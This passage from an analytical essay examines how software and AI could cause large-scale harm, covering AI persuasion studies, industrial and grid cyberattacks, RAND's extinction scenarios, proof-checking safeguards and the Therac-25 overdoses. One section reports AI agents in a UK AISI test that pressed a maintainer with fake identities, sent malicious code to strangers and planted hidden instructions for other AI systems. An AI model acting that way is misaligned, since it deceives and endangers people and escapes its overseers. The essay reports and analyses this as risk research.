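These effects faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes among people who answered a follow-up survey had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the conversation. The participants were paid to take part, and the gift cost them at most a pound. These results don't show that an AI system could persuade people to do something dangerous or control their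 opinions for years. But some harmful acts, such as opening an infected file or approving a payment, take only a moment, so a short-lived effect would be enough. An AI system can also hold far more conversations at once than a canvasser can.

### Agents on the open internet

The clearest recent evidence about the second channel comes from a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models. AISI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents on a simulated network. It gave them access to the live internet and switched off their developers' filters against cyber misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

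The actions were of several kinds:

- An agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project, and used fake identities to press the person who maintained it to approve the change.
- It sent messages and files to real people to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code.
- It planted hidden instructions where it expected other AI systems to pick them up.
- It left messages, accounts and other materials for agents working on the same problem, and later agents used some of them.

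The attempts on the software project began in the second channel but depended on the third, because a person had to approve the code before it could enter the project. The maintainer refused to approve it. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but said that in several cases the outcome was close and depended on human vigilance.

Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by one Mythos 5 agent, so they are not independent events. A mistake in the instructions for some runs also led agents to believe that they could not solve the problem without going outside its scope. AISI can't yet say when the Mythos 5 agent understood that it was dealing with real people. The runs therefore don't show how often agents would act this way in ordinary use, but they do show that current agents can.

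The programmer Simon Willison found the outcome "entirely unsurprising", given that AISI had provided internet access and disabled the filters. The set-up does explain much of what happened. As Scientific American also reported, the agents didn't break out of their test environment. But AISI had opened the connection so that agents could download tools, and hadn't expected them to use it to deceive strangers. AISI has since said that internet access must be justified each time, instead of being the default.

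Other tests have gone wrong in similar ways. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported in August that two independent testers had found new cases in which OpenAI and Anthropic models tried to compromise outside systems, sometimes successfully. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, and it disclosed a fourth incident in September.

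### How to measure influence

An assessment can begin with a list of the system's *interfaces and permissions*: every machine, program and group of people that receives its outputs, and what the system may do to each without approval. The list should also record how other people use the outputs. A technical diagram of Horizon would have shown branches, terminals and a central database, but not the contracts that made postmasters liable for a shortfall or the lawyers who used the data in court. Those contracts and lawyers gave the system most of its power to hurt people.

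The next factor is the *share of outputs that people or machines act on unchecked*. Wood wrote that people tended to remain "in the loop" with military weapons, but that some commanders wanted them only "on the loop" so that defence systems could react faster. A person in the loop approves each action, while a person on the loop supervises a system that acts by itself. Switching to the second arrangement raises the unchecked share even if the software stays the same. A human signature doesn't prove that anyone checked an output, because a reviewer may approve everything. An organisation can test its reviewers by planting outputs it knows to be wrong and counting how many they approve, much as the mammogram experiment did.

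The *number of people reached* matters because even a small error rate produces many errors when a system is widely used. If a system gives advice ten million times a day, 1 per cent of the advice is wrong, and people act on a third of the wrong advice, they take about 33,000 wrong actions a day. If a single clinic used the same system a hundred times a day, there would be about one wrong action every three days. These figures don't measure how serious each wrong action is, which depends on what the person taking it can do.

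The last measure is *reversibility*, meaning how much of the effect people can undo, how quickly and at what cost. An editor can correct a wrong word in a draft in seconds, but Horizon's harm has been much harder to undo, and some of it, including years in prison and deaths, is permanent. The Justice Gap's *1,500 Post Office victims await compensation from ‘re-traumatising’ redress system* (2026) reports that the authorities had quashed 611 convictions under an Act passed in 2024, and that claimants had received about £1.44 billion by the end of January 2026. Another 1,528 people were still waiting for an offer. A further 174 had not replied to official letters asking about their convictions, and a lawyer for the victims suggested that many people were too traumatised and mistrustful to deal with them.

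These measures don't combine into a single score, because a low value on one doesn't always make up for a high value on another. A system that gives a billion people easily corrected spelling advice is less worrying than one that acts on a single power station without approval.

### A condition that nearly all software meets

A sceptic may object that requiring influence on the real world can't separate dangerous software from the rest, because nearly every program has some indirect influence. A web page with a recipe, for example, can affect what someone cooks.

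The objection is correct if the condition is a yes-or-no test. Any widely used system has some influence on the world, so a critic can't dismiss the risk by claiming that it has none, and showing that it has some adds almost nothing to the case for worry. Wood's second condition also makes the first logically redundant, since any system with access to machinery that can seriously harm people can already influence the world. Adding a threshold wouldn't help much, because if the condition required enough influence to kill millions of people, it would assume most of what the other four are supposed to help establish.

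The condition is more useful when treated as a matter of degree, because people can then compare two systems, or the same system before and after a change. If a company lets its assistant send payments that an employee used to approve, the assistant's influence has grown, even though the model and its abilities haven't changed. Influence can also shrink without any change to the code. The Post Office could have removed most of Horizon's influence over its postmasters by no longer treating a shortfall on the screen as proof of a debt.

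## Access to the means of physical harm

Wood's second condition, access to physical mechanisms that can seriously harm people, is much harder to meet than the first. A spelling checker, for example, influences millions of people but can't injure them. Software isn't physically dangerous in itself, so it can do physical harm only by releasing something dangerous or withholding something people need. How much harm it does depends mostly on what it releases or withholds.

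*Stored energy and toxins* are found in weapons, chemical plants and the water behind dams. The amount stored and the number of people nearby limit the harm. A gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, and estimates of the death toll from the 1975 collapse of China's Banqiao dam range from tens of thousands to more than 200,000. Disasters of that size would have to happen in many places to kill millions, but a small number of nuclear weapons could kill that many.

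*Services that people depend on*, such as power, water and hospitals, do harm when they stop, and the harm grows with the number of people affected and the length of the outage. Hospitals have generators and towns have water tanks, so a blackout lasting a few hours kills few people. A blackout lasting weeks across a continent would stop water pumps, refrigeration and much medical care.

*Things that spread by themselves*, especially pathogens, have no such limit. If each infected person infects two others and nothing slows the spread, a single case leads to about a million new cases in the twentieth round of infection.

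How to measure access therefore depends on the target. For a plant, the relevant facts are how much hazardous material it holds and who lives nearby. For a service, they are how many people would lose it and how long repairs would take. For a pathogen, it may be enough to know whether the system could cause a single release.

### Attacks on plants

Stuxnet, a worm that attacked centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, is the best-known case of software wrecking machinery. The centrifuges spun uranium gas at high speed to separate its isotopes. *To Kill a Centrifuge*, by the control-system consultant Ralph Langner (2013), describes two attack routines in the worm. One made gas build up inside the centrifuges, and the other drove their rotors too fast. Help Net Security's *Researcher offers new perspective on Stuxnet-wielding sabotage program* explains that both were meant to damage the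 rotors. Meanwhile, the worm replayed recordings of normal readings, so the operators saw nothing wrong.

Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, reported that Iran had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. This model often broke, but not usually in such numbers, and they thought Stuxnet could have caused the failures.

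The attackers seem to have done less damage than they could have. In Dark Reading's *Stuxnet's Earlier Version Much More Powerful And Dangerous, New Analysis Finds*, Langner argues that they could have let the pressure rise until the gas solidified, destroying hundreds of centrifuges for each infected controller. Iranian engineers would then have found the cause fairly easily. The worm instead monitored the pressure closely, apparently to wear out the rotors without being detected. The number of broken centrifuges is therefore a poor measure of the damage the attackers' access allowed.

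In 2017, attackers targeted the safety system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The system, made by Schneider Electric, was separate from the controls that ran the plant. Such a system monitors pressures and temperatures and shuts the process down when a reading passes a dangerous limit. FireEye, the security company that investigated, reported that the attackers had taken over an engineering workstation and used malware called Triton to reprogram the safety controllers. During the attempt, some controllers failed an internal check, went into their safe state and stopped the plant. FireEye thought the attackers had probably caused this shutdown by mistake.

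The attack injured nobody. Disabling the safety system wouldn't have caused an explosion by itself, but it would have left the plant without automatic protection if the attackers had also pushed the process past its limits, or if something had gone wrong by chance. The attack failed partly because the attackers made an error and partly because the controllers were designed to stop the plant if they detected a possible fault.

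### Attacks on power grids

The first publicly acknowledged cyberattack to cause a blackout took place in Ukraine on 23 December 2015. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by the security training institute SANS and the American electricity industry's information-sharing centre, E-ISAC, reconstructs the attack. The attackers emailed infected Word and Excel documents to staff at the power companies and used the access they gained to steal passwords. They used the passwords to enter the network that controlled the grid, where they may have spent six months or more learning how it worked. They then struck three regional companies within half an hour, using the companies' own control software to disconnect substations.

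About 225,000 customers lost power. To slow the repairs, the attackers also damaged communication devices at substations, wiped computers and, in one case, flooded a call centre with thousands of calls. Staff drove to the substations and closed the circuit breakers by hand, and SANS reported that power was back within three to six hours. The joint study rated the effect on Ukraine's power system as a whole as low, because the outage was short and most customers in the country never lost power. The companies recovered quickly because staff could still operate the equipment by hand. SANS warned that companies more reliant on automation might not be able to restore large parts of their systems this way.

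In the 2015 attack, people operated the controls remotely and used malware mainly to gain access. On 17 December 2016, malware called Industroyer or CRASHOVERRIDE disrupted a substation near Kyiv semi-autonomously. According to OT Security Notes (2026), the attack cut off about 200 megawatts, roughly a fifth of the city's consumption, for an hour. *Anatomy of an attack* (2019) called its direct effects "rather unimpressive" compared with what the malware could have done.

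The security company Dragos found that the attackers had also tried to disable protective relays, which detect faults in the grid and isolate them. The attempt failed. If it had worked, a fault could have destroyed equipment when operators restored power, and replacing that equipment takes far longer than closing a breaker. SecurityWeek reports that the Dragos researcher Joe Slowik believes the attackers hoped for wider outages and physical destruction, though this is an inference from the code and the sequence of events.

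On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and low temperatures, attackers targeted at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland and a plant that supplied heat to nearly half a million customers, according to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the country's computer emergency team. At most of the farms, the attackers logged in to controllers through a default account and loaded corrupted firmware, which made the controllers restart endlessly. Grid operators lost contact with the farms, but the farms kept producing electricity. CERT Polska judged that the grid would have stayed stable even if all 30 had stopped. At the heating plant, security software detected and blocked malware designed to destroy data.

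A second heating plant, which supplied about 50,000 residents, came closer to failing. According to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, the attackers reached it through a wind farm. They took over the farm's mobile router, which gave them access to a private network run by the electricity distributor. A controller at the heating plant was on the same network and still had its default password. From there the attackers reached the plant's industrial controllers, stopped them and locked them with a new password, which shut down a steam turbine and a water treatment system.

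The staff began recovery work at about 7.30 a.m., while the attackers were still in the network. Maintenance was under way that day, and they assumed a contractor had made a mistake. They reset the controllers and reloaded backup copies of the programs, and no customer lost heat or electricity. Recovery required usable backups and people on site, but the staff didn't need to know that there had been an attack. A network setting that let any device on the private network contact any other had helped the attackers. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) notes that this setting was common in Poland and probably elsewhere.

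Investigators have attributed the attacks to different groups. The Hacker News (2026) reports that CERT Polska named a group linked to Russia's Federal Security Service, while the security companies ESET and Dragos had named another with moderate confidence.

People chose the targets and planned the operations in all these attacks, so the cases show what software can reach when people direct it, but give much less evidence about what it would do by itself. The AI agents that attacked Hugging Face acted without such direction, but they broke into a technology company rather than a power station.

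### The human toll

Investigators attributed no deaths to the plant or grid attacks. Attacks on hospitals provide better evidence about deaths, because hospitals record who dies and when.

The WannaCry attack of May 2017 used ransomware, malicious software that locks files and demands payment. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur et al., 2019) compared activity at English hospitals during the attack with its usual level. Infected hospitals admitted about 6 per cent fewer patients a day, with planned admissions falling by 9 per cent and emergency admissions by 4 per cent. The study found no difference in mortality. This makes a large immediate death toll very unlikely, but a few extra deaths would be hard to detect among the normal variation, and a delayed operation might cause harm months later.

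*Hacked to Pieces?* (2023), by Hannah Neprash, Claire McGlave and Sayeh Nikpay, estimates that from 2016 to 2021 ransomware attacks on American hospitals killed between 42 and 67 patients covered by Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65. The study looked at patients who were already in hospital when an attack began, because ambulances often go elsewhere during an attack and the patients who do arrive may be healthier or sicker than usual. Normally about 3 in 100 hospitalised Medicare patients die in hospital, but during an attack the figure rose to about 4 in 100. The estimate leaves out patients with other insurance and anyone who died because an ambulance had to travel further.

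In June 2024, criminals launched a cyberattack on Synnovis, a company that processes blood tests for several London hospitals. King's College Hospital confirmed a year later that a patient had died unexpectedly during the disruption. Its investigation found that several factors contributed to the death, including a long wait for a blood test result caused by the attack.

Accidents involving faulty software have killed more people than these attacks. In 2018 and 2019, flight-control software repeatedly pushed down the noses of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft after receiving false sensor readings, and both crashed. The table compares the death tolls from these attacks and accidents with one million deaths, the bottom of the catastrophic range.

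| Event | Deaths | Times smaller than one million | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synnovis attack | 1, with other causes | 1,000,000 | 6 |
| Ransomware at US hospitals, 2016–2021 | 42–67 | 15,000–24,000 | 4.2–4.4 |
| Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes | 346 | 2,900 | 3.5 |

Even if the true toll from American hospital ransomware were ten times the upper estimate, it would be about a thousand times too small to count as a global catastrophe. The gap is at least as large for lost services. If the 225,000 customers in Ukraine were households of two or three people, and all of them went without power for the full six hours, they lost about 3.4 million person-hours of electricity. A billion people without power for a month would lose 720 billion person-hours, about 200,000 times as much.

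These figures are good evidence that breaking into a hospital or power company does not quickly lead to mass death, but they are much weaker evidence about the worst that software could do. None of the events involved a nuclear weapon or a pathogen, the two things most able to kill millions, and we would learn almost nothing about those dangers by counting more ransomware deaths. The ransomware criminals wanted money, and Stuxnet's makers apparently wanted secrecy. An attacker who wanted as many deaths as possible would choose different targets and have no reason to limit the damage.

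The conditions that kept past tolls low can also change. Companies may save money by removing manual controls or dismissing the staff who know how to use them. Software may also gain access to many more machines. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the American research organisation RAND, warns that a single software update could put millions of robots under an attacker's control. It describes an imagined attack in which drones and driverless vehicles carry explosives to hundreds of oil and gas tanks around the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, while other vehicles block the roads to emergency services. About a million people live or work in the area.

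That scenario assumes far more capable AI and robots than the ones involved in past attacks, and it would not be a global catastrophe unless similar attacks happened elsewhere. Vermeer and colleagues think existing security practices could reduce most of the risk from robots if companies applied them properly. They also recommend specialised robots over general-purpose ones, since a robot that can only mow lawns is less useful to an attacker.

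### RAND's extinction scenarios

RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025, examines whether AI could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would try. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, lead author Michael Vermeer says that he and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They tested this hypothesis on nuclear war, pathogens and changes to the climate.

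The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* describes three routes to nuclear war that the RAND team considered: a government could put AI into its decisions about launching weapons, AI could deceive the people who make those decisions, or AI could gain unauthorised control. The team found no plausible way for any of these to cause extinction. Even if AI could launch all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads, people are too numerous and dispersed for the explosions to reach everyone. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there aren't enough warheads to irradiate all usable farmland. Vermeer nevertheless says such a war "would be cataclysmic".

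Pathogens came closer to meeting the team's test. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. A combination of pathogens could probably approach 100 per cent lethality, but communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to find and kill the survivors. This would require robots or human helpers, as well as computers that kept running after the people who maintained the power supply had died. The team could neither establish that the scenario was a likely extinction risk nor rule it out.

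Ordinary global warming didn't meet the test, because people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and persist for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes, less than the weight of annual plastic production, would make the whole planet uninhabitable. The team accepted this as a true extinction threat that might disprove its hypothesis, though it was unclear how AI would help cause it. An AI system would have to organise chemical production on an enormous scale and hide it from international monitoring.

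From these scenarios, RAND drew four requirements for an AI system to cause extinction:

1. It has the objective of causing human extinction.
2. It can control the key physical systems, such as those that launch missiles or manufacture chemicals.
3. It can persuade or deceive people into helping it and hiding what it is doing.
4. It can keep operating without people to maintain it.

Vermeer says the project would fail if any of the four capabilities were missing, and that none of the scenarios could happen by accident. But he also says someone could plausibly create an AI system with all four capabilities without intending to. In that case the extinction would still be deliberate on the system's part, even though people had created a system with that goal by accident.

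RAND's four requirements also depend on its threshold, which is human extinction. One million deaths is about one person in 8,000, whereas a pathogen that killed 9,999 people in 10,000 would still not meet RAND's threshold. A system that killed one million people wouldn't have to track down isolated survivors, so it might not need to outlast the people who maintain it. It also wouldn't need extinction as its objective. A nuclear war that began with a mistaken warning could kill many millions even if no person intended that result and no system had it as an objective, and false alarms have already occurred. Only the requirement to control physical systems clearly applies at the lower threshold, and even that control could be indirect, through people who act on false information. RAND's finding about nuclear weapons is therefore reassuring only about extinction.

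Because the report treats the scenarios one at a time, it also makes extinction look harder than it might be. RAND acknowledged that an attacker could combine methods, for example by releasing a pathogen and then launching nuclear weapons at the surviving population centres. It also warned that a much smaller population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch organisation that tries to draw public attention to such dangers, disputed the study's whole approach, arguing that an advanced AI system would have no reason to keep to the three methods RAND chose and that predicting the plans of something much more intelligent than oneself is unlikely to work. Its main objection was that a system wouldn't have to kill everyone to take control. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, or about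 0.01 per cent of the country's 9 million inhabitants. Once a system was in control, the Observatory argued, it could bring about extinction later, by any means and over any length of time.

The Observatory is right that killing everyone at once isn't the only route to extinction, and RAND's calculations don't cover a slow one. But its comparison with Rotterdam leaves out that the Dutch surrendered to an army that had already invaded, could bomb more cities, and went on to occupy the country for years. An AI system trying to do the same would need soldiers, robots or large numbers of people willing to obey it. The Observatory suggests that it could manipulate people through the media, or steal money and hire them. Either might work, but the system would still need access to physical force, and the Observatory doesn't show how it would get enough. The Observatory's appeal to unknown methods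 is a fair reason to doubt that RAND covered every danger, but without at least one worked example, nobody can estimate how likely those methods are to succeed.

### Guarding the dangerous equipment

Vermeer opposes halting AI development and recommends reducing the number of nuclear weapons, restricting the most powerful greenhouse gases and improving pandemic surveillance. These measures would reduce the harm any attacker could do, with or without AI. Another approach leaves the dangerous equipment in place but controls what it will do. The physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro proposed a strict version of this in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023).

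*Notes from BGI24* (Wood, 2024) describes tamperproof hardware that would guard critical equipment and permit an action only after receiving a mathematical proof that it was safe. For example, the makers of a DNA synthesiser, which produces genetic material from a typed sequence, would first specify exactly which sequences it must never make. Anyone placing an order, whether a person or an AI system, would have to send a proof that the order broke none of these rules. A small program inside the machine would check the proof line by line, and the machine would start only if every step was valid.

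The proposal relies on the fact that checking a proof is usually far easier than finding one, since a simple program can confirm that each step follows from the ones before it. The checker could therefore control a system much more capable than itself, regardless of who built that system or what its goals were. Neither persuasion nor deception could make an invalid proof valid. The same checker would stop a careless or malicious person. This is one of the most ambitious ways to defend the claim that people will constrain all dangerous software.

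Wood calls it an interesting research proposal, but objects that people would have to identify all the dangerous routes in advance. Even if they guarded every factory now able to make dangerous pathogens, an AI system might invent a way to make them from materials and processes that everyone had wrongly thought safe. A valid proof that the action followed the rules would not prevent the disaster, because the rules would not cover the new method.

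Some means of physical harm are easier to guard than others. Governments know where their warheads and large dams are, and engineers can specify limits for many of the machines involved, such as how far a floodgate may open. Biology is much harder to guard because the equipment is widespread and nobody can list every genetic sequence that might be dangerous. Guarding the known routes can't guarantee safety, but it is still worth doing because it would force an attacker to find a new one.

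In services such as electricity supply, refusing an action can itself do harm. A circuit breaker may have to open within a fraction of a second to protect a power line, and a guard that blocked the command until it received a proof could allow the line to be damaged. Engineers would have to decide in advance which commands need a proof and what the equipment should do without one.

People also have to install the guards and turn them on. Some of the controllers that attackers disabled in Poland had a much simpler protection, a feature that could check the digital signature on new firmware before accepting it. CERT Polska found that this feature was off on every controller that supported it, and that attackers could have used a known flaw to bypass it anyway.

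## Opacity

Wood's third condition is that a system operates "in ways which we might fail to understand or anticipate". Almost any large program meets this condition, since people might fail to understand it. Wood words the condition much more strongly in his one-line summary of the list, where the software operates "outside our understanding". Opacity is better defined as the degree to which the people responsible for a system can't predict or explain what it will do.

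People call a system opaque for four different reasons:

- *Nobody specified the behaviour.* The designers of a calculator may never have decided what it should display after a division by zero, although anyone can try it and find out.
- *Nobody can predict it.* A lottery program draws numbers that nobody can guess. It does so exactly as specified, and its records may fully explain each draw afterwards.
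- *Nobody can explain it afterwards.* The makers of a spam filter may correctly predict that it will catch 99 per cent of junk mail, yet be unable to say why it blocked one particular letter.
- *Someone keeps it secret.* Some Fujitsu employees knew that Horizon could produce false losses, but the postmasters who had to pay for them did not.

Disclosure removes secrecy, and a better specification can cover behaviour that nobody had thought about, but unpredictable or inexplicable behaviour may require a different design. To make software safe, its developers need to foresee harmful outcomes, which they can sometimes do without foreseeing each step. The makers of a chess program, for example, can't foresee its moves, but they can be fairly sure that it will beat them.

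### Why readable code can surprise its authors

An ordinary program can hide some of what it does, even though a programmer can read its instructions one by one. The computer scientist David Parnas explained why after resigning from a panel that advised the American government on the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shoot down nuclear missiles in flight. *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985) compares software with the products of older kinds of engineering. A bridge behaves continuously within its normal range, meaning that a small change in the load produces a small change in the bending. An engineer who has tested the bridge at ten tonnes and at twenty knows roughly what will happen at fifteen. Software lacks this continuity, so testing a program on the inputs 10 and 20 would not reveal an instruction that applies only to 15.

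Discontinuous devices built before computers had so few states that engineers could test them all. A program that stores just ten 32-bit numbers has 2³²⁰ possible states, or about 10⁹⁶, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Computer chips also have enormous numbers of states, but they consist of many copies of a few small circuits, each of which manufacturers can test completely. Programs rarely have this repetitive structure.

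The usual remedy is to divide a program into small modules and analyse each one. Parnas recommended this, but he warned that surprises would remain because nobody can keep in mind all the conditions that arise when the modules interact. The difficulty grows when several processes run at once, since the order of events can differ each time. Programmers rely on trial and error, and companies release software when new errors are found slowly enough for managers to accept. Parnas thought this could never work for missile defence, because nobody could test the system under realistic conditions and a nuclear attack would be over before anyone could correct a fault.

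Perrow had made a related argument about industrial plants in his book *Normal Accidents* (1984). He thought serious accidents were inevitable in systems that combined complex interaction, in which small failures affect one another in ways operators can't see or understand at the time, with tight coupling, in which each step follows quickly from the last, leaving little time to intervene. In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a light showed that the controls had signaled a valve to close. The operators took it to mean that the valve had closed, but it was stuck open.

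### The Therac-25 overdoses

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had both of Perrow's features. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave massive overdoses to six patients in the United States and Canada. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) traces two of its software faults from the code to the overdoses they caused.

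The Therac-25 could treat people with electrons or X-rays. For electrons, it used a weak beam that magnets spread over the treatment area. For X-rays, it used a beam with about 100 times the current, which struck a target to produce the X-rays, and a filter then absorbed much of the radiation. A turntable moved the right equipment into place. The main danger was that the strong beam might come on without the target and filter in its path. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent this, but for the Therac-25 the manufacturer, AECL, relied mainly on software.

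On 21 March 1986, an operator at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and returned to the bottom of the screen, all within eight seconds. Inside the program, the following happened:

1. When the cursor first reached the bottom of the screen, the program recorded that data entry was complete. That record showed only that the cursor had been there, and it did not change when the operator went back.
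2. The data-entry routine had already read "X-ray". It loaded the beam settings for X-rays and began setting the machine's bending magnets, which took about eight seconds.
3. The routine was meant to look for corrections while it waited. But it looked only while a certain marker was set, and it cleared the marker at the end of the first of several short delays. It therefore missed the change to electrons.
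4. Another part of the program, running at the same time, read the corrected letter and moved the turntable to the electron position.
5. No part of the program compared the turntable's position with the beam settings, and the screen showed "beam ready".

The operator turned on the beam. The doctor had prescribed a radiation dose of 180 rads, but later simulations suggested that the patient received between 16,500 and 25,000 in less than a second, over about a square centimetre. The machine stopped, displayed "Malfunction 54" and reported a dose far below the one requested. It often paused for harmless reasons, so the operator pressed the key to continue. Because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken, she did not know that the patient was getting up to fetch help when the beam hit him again. He died five months later.

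AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day without reproducing the malfunction, and one reportedly said that it could not overdose a patient. The centre began using it again on 7 April. Four days later the same operator made the same correction, and a second patient received a fatal overdose. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with her until they could produce the malfunction at will. It occurred only when she typed quickly, so a careful tester who entered the data slowly would not have found it. An AECL engineer could not reproduce it until Hager told him to type faster.

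The other fault, even simpler, was a counter that overflowed. Before each treatment, the program ran a set-up routine several hundred times, adding one to the counter on each pass, and it checked the turntable only if the counter was not zero. The counter was a single byte, which can't hold a number above 255, so on every 256th pass it went back to zero and the program skipped the check. At Yakima, Washington, in January 1987, an operator gave the "set" command just as the counter reached zero. The beam came on with no target in place, and a patient who should have received 86 rads may have received 8,000 to 10,000.

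These accidents involved every kind of opacity. Nobody had specified what the machine should do if an operator corrected an entry while the magnets were moving. Nobody predicted what it did, and for weeks nobody could explain it. AECL also refused to let the hospitals see the source code. By the Tyler physicist's account, the company told him it knew of no other overdoses, although a Canadian clinic had reported one the previous summer. AECL's 1983 safety analysis had excluded programming errors. It gave the event "computer selects wrong energy" a probability of one in a hundred billion, and Leveson and Turner found no justification for the figure.

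The Therac-20 also had the data-entry fault. At the University of Chicago, the fault blew fuses whenever a new class of students started making unusual corrections, but it injured nobody because the independent circuits kept the beam from turning on. Leveson and Turner therefore see little point in trying to make such a machine safe by looking for individual bugs. They argue that almost any complex program will do something unexpected under some conditions, and that AECL's basic mistakes were poor engineering practice and a design that depended on the software being right.

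### The limits of testing

AECL's quality assurance manager told hospitals that the company had tested the Therac-25's software for 2,700 hours, then explained that he meant 2,700 hours of use. Even without a failure, those hours would have shown very little. If a system fails at a constant average rate of λ times per hour, the probability that it runs for *t* hours without failing is e^(−λt). To be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below λ, a tester needs this probability to be at most 5 per cent, which requires about 3/λ hours without a failure. So 2,700 hours without a failure would support only the claim that the software fails less than once every 900 hours on average.

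Regulators often expect the most critical equipment in airliners to fail less than once in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) calculates how long it would take to show this by testing. If testers run *n* copies and stop after *r* failures, the expected duration is *r*/(λ*n*), where λ is the failure rate. At a rate of one failure in a billion hours, testing one copy until it fails would take an expected billion hours, or about 114,000 years. The paper's own example is ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion probability of failure during a ten-hour flight, and would take 1.14 million years with one copy or 114 years with 10,000. A single failure is also poor evidence of the underlying rate. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below one in a billion hours, a tester would need three billion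 hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years with one copy.

Developers could try to avoid this problem by correcting each bug they find and extrapolating the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the chance of failure per input had fallen from 98 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent as programmers removed six bugs. If that trend continued, the program would become reliable enough after they had removed 23, but finding the last of these would take about 340,000 years. The trend might also end before then. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a standard that gives no guidance on predicting reliability from factors such as a program's structure or defect rate, because no available method gave trustworthy results.

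Faster computers have made very long simulated tests feasible. A million simulated copies running for six weeks would provide a billion hours of testing. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accepted this in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their own work on the problem twenty years earlier, but they pointed out that doubt then shifts to other questions, such as whether the test set-up can reliably recognise a wrong answer. The simulation also has to include the situations that will cause trouble in real use, such as the fast typing that triggered the fault at Tyler.

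A chatbot that holds ten million conversations a day will reach a billion in a little over three months, enough for its developer to estimate quite precisely how often common failures occur. By then, however, the public has already encountered those failures, and the developer may have replaced the model. Learning from public use is acceptable for minor failures, such as bad recipes, but not for one that could kill a million people the first time it happened.

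### What proof can do

A proof can cover every possible input, including those that no tester would think of. Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, sets a limit on proofs about programs that is easy to overstate. The theorem concerns properties of what programs compute, rather than how their code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for *every* program whether it has the property.

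No algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will ever output a given command, such as "open the valve". Such an algorithm could be used to tell whether any program will ever finish running, which Alan Turing showed that no algorithm can do for all programs. To find out whether a program P finishes, one could write a new program that runs P with its outputs suppressed and then outputs "open the valve". The new program outputs the command if and only if P finishes, so checking whether it ever does would settle whether P finishes.

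Strictly, the theorem applies to idealised computers with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of states, which a checker could in principle examine one by one, but 10⁹⁶ states are too many to check in practice. People can still prove that a particular program never opens the valve, and an automatic checker that sometimes answers "don't know" can still be useful. Operators can refuse to run anything the checker hasn't approved. They will turn away some harmless programs, but they won't let a dangerous one through if the checker is sound. The proof-checking hardware that Tegmark and Omohundro proposed relies on this approach.

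In 1985, Parnas was pessimistic about proving programs correct. The proofs he had seen covered programs of well under 500 lines, and he added that a program could satisfy its specification and still do the wrong thing, because the specification might be mistaken. Proofs can now cover much larger programs. In 2009, researchers in Australia completed a machine-checked proof that about 8,700 lines of C code in seL4 did exactly what a formal specification required. seL4 is the small core of an operating system that controls which programs may use which parts of a computer. The researchers assumed that the hardware, the startup code, some assembly code and the compiler, which translates C into machine instructions, all worked correctly. They later removed the need to trust the compiler by checking its output directly.

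CompCert, a C compiler developed under the French computer scientist Xavier Leroy, has a proof that the translated program behaves as the original allows. The proof assumes that the mathematical descriptions of C and of the processor are accurate, and it doesn't cover programs that break the rules of C. In 2011, researchers at the University of Utah tested a range of compilers on randomly generated programs and found hundreds of bugs. Some were in unproven parts of CompCert, but the researchers found no wrong translations by the proven parts in six years of processor time.

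That is strong evidence for one compiler. Littlewood and Strigini complained in the same year that nobody was systematically recording how often a "proved" property later turned out to be false, which made it hard to say how much confidence proofs deserved in general. Johnson and Butler argued in *Design for Validation* that life-critical systems such as those in airliners require proof, but that proof is tractable only if the system is designed to suit formal methods. The Therac-25's program, in which several processes changed the same variables without proper coordination, would have been a very poor candidate.

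### Learned models

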